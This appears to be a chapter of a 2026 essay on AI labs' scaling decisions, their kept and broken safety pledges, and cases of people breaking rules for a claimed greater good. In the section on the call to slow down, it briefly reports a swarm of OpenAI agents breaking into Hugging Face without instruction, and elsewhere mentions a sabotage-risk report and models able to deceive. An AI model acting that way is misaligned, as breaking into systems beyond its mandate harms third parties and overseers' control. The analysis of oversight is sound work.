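In 2017 Christiano, then at OpenAI, published a method for teaching AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. His co-authors included his manager, Dario Amodei. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to score well on those predictions. The team used this method to teach systems Atari games and simulated movement, with people judging less than 1% of what the systems did.

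Christiano expected this method to fail eventually, because some harmful actions look good to the person judging them. He wanted a basic version so that researchers could test stronger methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He planned to have the basic version working on language models by mid-2018, and later said his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic.

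The method was worth testing only on better language models. Hao reports that Amodei wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, so he helped to build larger ones. He then argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible without immediately releasing the results, to give it a lead. He proposed training GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at a time when ten were a luxury for a doctoral student.

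The part of the plan about holding back failed. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through Microsoft sooner than Amodei had intended. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback, and analysts estimated that the product had 100 million monthly users by January.

Christiano defended the research in 2023. He guessed that his work at OpenAI up to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He argued that other companies would have adopted human feedback once it was worth money, and that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations.

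A critic answered that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the model before it, and that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up the same process. Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon behaved so badly towards some users that the critic called it economically unviable, and an outside researcher guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. Others thought Microsoft had used the method but trained the chatbot poorly, so the case is weak evidence of how much human feedback mattered.

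The two sides were closer than they first appeared. The critic thought ChatGPT had drawn an extra $10 billion into AI, or 2 to 5% of an annual total of $200 to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that figure. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have caused a delay of one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. These are guesses, but even the longest delay is under four months.

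Neither estimate covers the critic's main worry, that Microsoft and Google were now competing directly and would make regulation harder. Christiano conceded that the stronger methods he had hoped to test needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else and waited for others to develop human feedback. He also said the best argument that safety-minded people did harm concerns their part in training large language models, not human feedback.

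### Anthropic and the frontier

Amodei led much of that training. In 2021 he and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Hao reports that they distrusted Altman, wanted more control themselves, and felt they had to leave quickly because the cost of training a leading model was rising.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that they hoped Anthropic would build AI carefully, publish its safety methods and win customers and staff by doing so, and that competitors would copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

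In March 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began selling Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Holding Claude back may have delayed the boom in chatbots, but by some months at most, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

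Soon afterwards, a leaked Anthropic pitch to investors described a plan to spend $1 billion over 18 months building a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day. In July 2023 Claude could take in about three times as much text at once as ChatGPT. In October 2024 Anthropic was the first to release an agent that operated a computer by itself, though it worked poorly. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 the company was winning the race.

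A critic on the EA Forum argued in 2025 that the researchers who went on to found and lead Anthropic had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the start. The critic admits that the post is not a balanced analysis, that Anthropic's early releases were not major advances and that the company has been less reckless than OpenAI. But the critic still considers Anthropic reckless, and argues that its founders gave the industry both a method for scaling and a reassuring reason to use it. Before they left OpenAI, they had published research, available to any competitor, showing how models improve with more data and computing power.

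Anthropic's 2023 statement was narrower than many readers thought. In it, the company described what it generally did and promised to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities, but it didn't promise to stay behind the frontier. Anyone who joined or funded Anthropic because they thought it would never lead was relying on something the company hadn't promised there.

Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still have competed, with one fewer strong rival. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and helped scale its models or restrained it from inside. The industry might also have been slower to adopt some safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying safeguards to a model's abilities, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published their own. This fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic's example was not the only cause, because organisers of a government summit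 in Britain had also asked the leading companies for such policies.

### Scaling early to avoid a sudden jump

Some people who helped to speed up AI thought that speed could make it safer. Chips keep improving whether or not AI labs use them, and people in AI safety call the unused computing power a "hardware overhang". If labs hold back for years and then one of them spends heavily, AI could go from harmless to dangerous in a single step. If they scale up steadily, researchers can study each generation and governments have time to react. Altman argued in 2023 that faster progress now might mean a slower and safer transition later. Christiano thinks, in hindsight, that the effect was real, and guesses that it outweighed all the extra safety research that a slower five years would have allowed.

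Suppose that in 2024 the largest model anyone can afford to train has a size of 1, that this limit rises tenfold every two years, and that AI becomes dangerous at 1,000. Labs that scale steadily build models of size 10 in 2026, 100 in 2028 and 1,000 in 2030. Labs that wait until 2030 reach 1,000 in the same year but have no practice on the sizes in between, so scaling early is clearly better under these assumptions.

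The EA Forum critic objects that using more chips leads companies to make more. Microsoft built new data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia increased production. If demand makes the limit rise tenfold every year instead, steady scaling reaches 1,000 in 2027. Researchers still see every intermediate size, but they have one year with each instead of two, so they have three fewer years overall. The argument for early scaling therefore depends on how strongly supply responds to demand, and the response so far looks strong.

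Early scaling might still be worthwhile if researchers learn much more from a year of studying capable models than from a year of studying weak ones. Amodei (2026) takes this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria, and thinks today's models offer far more to learn from.

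On this view, labs should hurry through the uninformative years and slow down in the informative ones. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he also says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, because AI increasingly helps build its successors. So far, labs have hurried but mostly have not slowed down. People who defended early scaling as a way to gain time later were relying on a slowdown they could not arrange alone.

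### Someone will build it, so better us

The founders of all three labs could argue that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so it is better for careful people to build it. This argument works only if their entry makes little difference to when AI arrives and a large difference to how safe it is.

Whether founding a careful AI lab lowers the risk of catastrophe can depend on how much it speeds up dangerous AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra year of preparation lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and that a careful lab at the frontier lowers it by 3 points through its research and example. If founding the lab brings dangerous AI forward by six months, the risk falls by 2 points overall, but if it does so by two years, the risk rises by 1 point. The break-even point is a year and a half.

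Estimates of the real figure differ by far more than that. The EA Forum critic guesses OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks covers only the decision to release ChatGPT, and he thinks large trends matter more than individual companies. Hao's evidence suggests OpenAI was hard to replace in 2019. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without showing exactly what the technology would be good for. A founder in 2026 would be much easier to replace. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

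Rivals reacted, though not equally or at once. After GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into large language models. Researchers at Meta asked for more computing power, but their managers were not interested. Chinese companies treated language models as one project among many until ChatGPT showed that the models could make money. Competitors seem to have responded more to a commercial success than to a research result. This supports Christiano's defence of the 2017 paper better than it supports the decision to sell access to GPT-3.

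The argument has also helped to create its own evidence. Altman and Musk pointed to Google, which by then owned a lab that people worried about AI had helped to fund. Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, which Altman and Musk had started as a safer alternative to Google. Each new group was probably right that somebody else was building powerful AI, but partly because an earlier group had reasoned in the same way. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports the commentator Liron Shapira's view that if Anthropic builds AI, everybody else can claim that doing so is acceptable. The YouTuber Rob Miles, who debated him, thinks that Anthropic is well placed to work on safety but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

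A lab's influence and its contribution to the race are hard to separate. Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. With the invented numbers above, a leader that brings dangerous AI forward by a year has a net gain of 1 point. If a lab in second place kept two-thirds of the leader's influence and brought dangerous AI forward by only three months, its net gain would be 1.5 points, and the careful lab should choose not to lead.

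Anthropic does not seem to accept that conclusion. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes complaints by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, about the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place" and its deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices that Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Zvi agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

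Founders and investors also profited. Google acquired DeepMind, and Microsoft gained a large interest in OpenAI. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Making money from a decision gives founders a motive to use uncertainty as an excuse, as Exley's participants did, though it does not make their reasons false. The people who could have checked such reasoning were often investors or employees with shares.

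These histories cannot show whether the decisions were right. Nobody can rerun the 2010s without DeepMind, so every estimate of what would otherwise have happened depends on somebody's model of the industry. A list of safety-minded decisions that people remember will also contain too many that sped AI up, because people who decided against founding a lab left no company to study, and a researcher who kept a discovery secret may have slowed AI without anyone knowing. Even a perfect estimate of any speed-up would not reveal its effect on risk, because AI has not yet turned out well or badly.

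Still, several of the founders' predictions about their own conduct failed within a few years. OpenAI became a business, and it sold GPT-3 while Amodei wanted to wait. This weakens the argument for entering a race on the grounds that one will behave differently from the others, because investors and competitors will probably put pressure on the new entrant too. A rule against advancing the frontier would have avoided that pressure, but it would have given the founders less influence over the industry, and perhaps none.

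### The call to slow down, and what followed

Lab employees asked for a slower pace before Amodei did, in a July 2026 staff letter that his September essay links to. If Jasmine Wang's guess about the petition on pacing is right, about nine in ten employees at frontier labs did not sign it. Signing was consistent with the argument for careful insiders, since a person can keep building AI while asking a government to slow everyone at once.

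The September essay gives two reasons for the change of mind. One is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The other is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. He proposed that labs give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states.

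Anthropic committed only to the first step, letting outsiders watch. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this is not the same as slowing down, and that the other steps depended on other people. Karpf asks why anyone should trust Amodei to set the pace when his company is winning, and wants regulation instead. Amodei has asked for regulation too, but his critics can reasonably reply that the leading company loses least if everyone slows down together.

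The first response supported his idea of a Race to the Top, as Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public.

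On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. So the company slowed down without waiting for its rivals, which it had not promised in September to do. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. But Amodei had said that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year.

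Anthropic also plans a much shorter waiting period than Amodei wants for the whole industry. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new leading model to improve the next one, while Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days. He says he wants a law because a company that waited that long alone could fall well behind rivals who are only a few months away, which is also the reason each lab has always had for not stopping first.

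Anthropic continued to release frontier models in the meantime, launching Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they meant to moderate the pace, not to stop. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access that employees have, to protect their trade secrets.

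Zvi accepts that Anthropic can lead other labs to adopt better practices, but he thinks even its best practices are far from good enough, so racing to superintelligence to spread them is not worth it. Amodei answers that careful building can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Zvi says Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice in time.

The delay is a small test of the claim that a careful lab only hands the lead to others by holding back. If Anthropic's rivals use the six weeks to pull ahead, the claim will look stronger. If they delay too, or if the order of the labs hardly changes, the claim will be harder to use as a reason against waiting longer.

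## Promises by AI companies and what became of them

The founders of the leading labs misjudged how they would behave under pressure from investors and competitors, which is different from breaking a promise. AI companies have also made written pledges, which outsiders can compare with what the companies later did. This comparison is a little unfair to the companies that promised most, since they had more promises to break.

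### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the final stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

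If every lab made this promise and kept it, the lab in second place would have no reason to cut corners near the end of the race. But only OpenAI made it, and the Charter lets OpenAI decide whether a rival has the right values and how close it is to building AGI. By September 2026 Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, so an outsider could argue that the condition for helping a rival was close to being met. OpenAI could answer that the two companies were level, or that Anthropic was not careful enough to deserve its help, and nobody has the authority to decide who is right.

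It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still stands. In April 2026 Sam Altman published five new principles for the company, which according to index.vn do not mention stepping aside. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) reports that the clause is gone, but OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026. The campaign group Not For Private Gain had also listed the clause, with the rest of the Charter, among the commitments that survived the company's restructuring.

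### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised computing power, only a much smaller share of the regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Quartz adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

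One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, or 5% in each. It could also have meant 2% a year for three years and 14% in the last, in which case nobody could have called the promise broken before the summer of 2026. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, and moved its work into other research (Goldman, 2024).

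Leike had just resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. They may have left for other reasons. Only insiders could see how OpenAI allocated its chips, so the public learned about the shortfall from departing employees and anonymous sources.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

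The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the next level's safety requirements.

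Anthropic's policy included a margin of error. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and it meant the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed would therefore be tested again before it reached the dangerous level. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

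Anthropic also wrote in the policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise it expected most changes to be small, and its board had to approve them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

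Over the next two years Anthropic relaxed parts of the policy and recorded the changes on its website. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also gave up the sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. Two months later it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, just after it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand.

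By then the policy also had a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its requirements if another company passed a danger threshold without proper safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in its 2023 policy.

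### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced the pledge with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

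In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it could not use them to persuade others to act. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which did not prove that they were dangerous but meant that the company could not use those tests to show they were safe. Governments had also moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, since RAND had judged that the highest level of security would probably need help from national security agencies.

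Anthropic says it refused to define the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, because that would have undermined the policy's purpose. This was more honest than keeping the pledge in name only. But Anthropic also concedes in the post that it met the ASL-3 requirements on its own at reasonable cost, and it admits in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while reckless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic dropped its pledge because of a forecast about what keeping it would do.

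Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on how rivals are doing. If Anthropic develops a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it has committed to waiting until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. It will also wait if it cannot make that case but has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can. Neither condition is likely to hold often. The leading companies are usually too close together for the first. As for the second, if there were five competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of having clearly adequate safeguards, all five would have them only 17% of the time.

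The policy also allows Anthropic to defend a risky step by pointing to the risks other companies already impose. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the company set up, must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it postponed its next training run though no rule required it to.

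### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each company agreed to name the level of risk it considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

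METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found in March 2025 that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. The one from Elon Musk's company xAI was only a draft. The count measures publication, which is much easier to check than whether a company would cancel a model.

The companies also chose their own thresholds, so a lenient company could keep its promise more easily than a strict one. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, which do not excuse a company because its rivals are reckless. It now refuses to follow its own safety recommendations unilaterally. That is hard to reconcile with the promise about extreme cases, unless the level of risk it considers intolerable is well above the level its recommendations allow.

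### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's six members have company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

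METR may publish its findings without approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR may say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

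Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, METR is there by invitation. It can tell the public what it finds but cannot stop a training run.

According to UA.News, OpenAI's matching commitment was still a promise in mid-October, before the partial access that Zvi later criticised.

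On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to keep an internal team that checks the monitoring, to bring in outside auditors and to have their boards oversee the work. The White House was considering at the time whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

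After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to deadlines for the accord. They would form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* also reports that each company "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January. These deadlines let outsiders see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't ensure that the auditor is any good. A company could apparently meet all of them and still release a model that its auditor considered unsafe.

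Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's approach to independent assessment a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her own firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair because an auditor who depends on a lab for work has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's criteria for its evaluators rule out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially, and the accord would be stronger if every signatory applied the same criteria.

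### Why some pledges held

| Pledge | Were rivals bound? | Could outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: assist a safer project that is ahead (2018) | No | No, OpenAI judges the condition | Never applied, absent from the 2026 principles |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for superalignment (2023) | No | No | Not kept, according to Fortune's sources |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready (2023) | No | Partly, through its published reports | ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, pledge dropped in 2026 |
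| Seoul: publish a safety framework (2024) | The other signatories | Yes | 12 of 20 by March 2025 |
| Anthropic: admit outside evaluators (2026) | OpenAI promised to match it | Yes, METR can describe its access | Begun within 33 days |

The pledges that companies kept were easy to check, but keeping them also carried little risk of falling behind. Publishing a framework or giving six people desks does not let a rival take the lead, whereas stopping a training run might. There are too few cases to tell how much being easy to check mattered. A better test would be a pledge that outsiders could easily verify but that could put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one comes closest.

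Binding rivals probably matters most for pledges to slow down. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if two leading labs race, 4% if both pause and 11% if only the careful one pauses. Pausing without conditions then lowers the risk if the probability p that the rival follows is above one in seven (4p + 11(1 − p) = 10). Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 depends on its rivals being unlikely enough to follow, but the company gives no estimate of that probability.

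A lab that promises to pause if the other lab pauses avoids the 11% outcome. But if both labs make this promise, each can wait forever for the other to pause first, and each needs a way to see whether the other has stopped. The embedded evaluators are valuable partly because they could help with this second problem, even though they cannot stop anything. Labs that admit the same kind of inspector could make conditional promises and check whether the other has paused.

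### Whether open revision breaks a promise

Anthropic followed its own procedure when it changed the pledge. It had said the policy would evolve, and the policy's rules allowed the board to change it, so a reader who had studied the 2023 version knew that the pledge could change. Anthropic also published the new text with its reasons, which was far more open than OpenAI's silence about the superalignment team's computing power.

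Revising rules can also make them better. Anthropic found that testing every three months produced worse tests, and a company that could never correct such a mistake would be following a bad rule for the sake of consistency. Hare would add that rules are best revised in a calm moment. Anthropic changed its policy before it reached the higher levels, rather than waiting until it had an expensive model that the policy barred it from using.

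However, on 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that its latest model had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model anyway. Even so, a company that expects to face a constraint soon has a motive to find reasons to remove it.

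Semafor quotes a board member who wrote that the new policy avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. His story is the usual example of precommitment, which means binding oneself now to an action one may later be tempted to drop. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But competitors were always likely to be doing so when the pledge became hard to keep. If that is a good enough reason to drop it, the 2023 pledge gave outsiders little assurance about the one situation it was written for. Sceptics had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, and they were right about the pause.

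A pledge can constrain a company even when the company is free to revise it. Anthropic says its policy made staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and that it built better filters against requests about biological weapons to comply. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that other labs soon adopted similar frameworks, and that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The pledge seems to have constrained Anthropic where complying took effort and money but did not threaten its position.

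Companies could make pledges firmer without making them permanent. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic need only publish a change by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object or adjust. Requiring a year's notice before any loosening would give rivals and governments time to respond. Requiring an outside body's consent, rather than just consulting it, would also help. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are slow to change for the same reason. The drawback is that a company would sometimes have to follow a bad rule for a year, which could be a long time in AI.

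Nobody has measured how much trust Anthropic lost through its change. METR could confirm Anthropic's next pledge, on evaluators, so outsiders did not have to take Anthropic's word for it. The change may also hurt other companies, since a lab that sincerely promises to pause must now explain why it would behave differently from the company best known for that promise.

Suppose that the researcher joined her lab partly because it had promised to pause before building anything like what she has seen in its plans, and that the lab then openly revised the promise. Her confidentiality agreement did not depend on that promise, so the revision does not release her from it, though she may feel that it does. Nor does the revision make a leak more likely to help. It is mainly evidence that the lab may not stop just because it once said it would, which makes an internal objection less promising. If the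 lab is justified because it revised its promise openly, she can do the same by telling her employer that she no longer accepts the terms and giving up her access. She would still have to keep the secrets she has already learned.

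## Cases of rule-breaking for a greater good

Anthropic revised its promise publicly and by its own procedure. Other people who spoke of a greater good have broken the law, and some of them gave money to AI safety or feared AI. Critics of effective altruism often cite these cases as proof of where consequentialism leads. This criticism is fair only if the people involved acted on their estimates of the consequences, which is hard to establish.

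### The FTX fraud

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he wanted to get rich so he could give the money away. His foundation paid for research on AI risk, and in 2022 his companies put $500 million into Anthropic. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them, because it had secretly passed billions of dollars of their money to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. A New York jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. Bankman-Fried denied stealing the money and appealed.

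Eight months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (2 × 0.51), so a person who looks only at expected value never stops. After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 in 840.

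Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda Research and pleaded guilty, testified that Sam Bankman-Fried rejected utilitarian arguments for rules against lying and stealing, and thought "the only moral rule that mattered" was to maximise utility. If so, he had considered sophisticated consequentialism and rejected it. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her testimony fits what he told Tyler Cowen. Judge Lewis Kaplan also thought Bankman-Fried had gambled, and said at sentencing that Bankman-Fried regretted having made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

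Other evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried's philosophy mattered less. Days after FTX collapsed, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him privately whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, but added that this wasn't all of it. The lawyer who took over FTX in bankruptcy said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". William MacAskill, the philosopher who had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money for charity, has argued that no careful calculation would have supported the fraud, since exposure was bound to hurt the causes Bankman-Fried cared about. MacAskill also cites the business scholar Eugene Soltes, who interviewed nearly fifty convicted executives for *Why They Do It* and found that most had hardly weighed the consequences.

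Both explanations could be partly right. Plenty of people commit fraud without a theory of ethics, so Bankman-Fried might have done the same without his. But someone who believes that a rule against taking customers' money matters only for its consequences has one less reason to stop when he is short of cash. MacAskill's argument shows that Bankman-Fried calculated badly or not at all, and a defender of firm rules would expect people under pressure to do that.

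The bankruptcy estate recovered enough to promise most customers about 118% of what their accounts had been worth in November 2022, partly by selling the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion. Customers still missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices. Kaplan gave Bankman-Fried no credit for the recovery and compared him to a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas and wins. A consequentialist who judges acts by their expected results would also give him no credit, because nobody could have counted on the shares doing so well.

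### The Zizian killings

The Zizians are a small, loose group around Jack LaSota, who blogged under the name Ziz and moved to the San Francisco area to work on AI risk. LaSota attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation close to the AI safety movement, and then fell out with its leaders. Six people, including two members of the group, have died in violence that investigators connect with it.

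In 2022, prosecutors say, several members attacked their landlord in Vallejo, California, during a dispute over rent. He survived and shot one of them dead. In January 2025 somebody killed him before he could testify, and prosecutors charged an associate of the group with murdering him to silence him. Three days later, a US Border Patrol agent and another member died in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont. Federal prosecutors charged the surviving member with the agent's murder and announced in August 2025 that they would seek the death penalty. The defendant pleaded not guilty. Police have also investigated whether the group was involved in the shooting of a Pennsylvania couple whose daughter, a member, denies killing them. LaSota faced gun and trespassing charges in 2025 but no murder charge, and by the end of that year no jury had reached a verdict on any of the killings.

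Prosecutors allege motives involving a rent dispute and a witness, which have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. LaSota's blog did contain an unusual theory about threats, according to the journalist Evan Ratliff, who reconstructed the group's history for WIRED. The theory was that a person should never give in to a threat, whatever the immediate consequences, because others will then learn that threatening her is pointless.

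That is closer to Parfit's slave, who trains himself to ignore threats and dies over a coconut, than to a naive consequentialist. Nobody has shown that the theory caused any of the deaths. If it did contribute, the case illustrates the danger of binding oneself to a policy and following it into disaster, which sophisticated consequentialists also face.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a burning device at a San Francisco property owned by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to FBI agent Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), he was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" that named AI executives and investors. He had written that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must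 lead by example".

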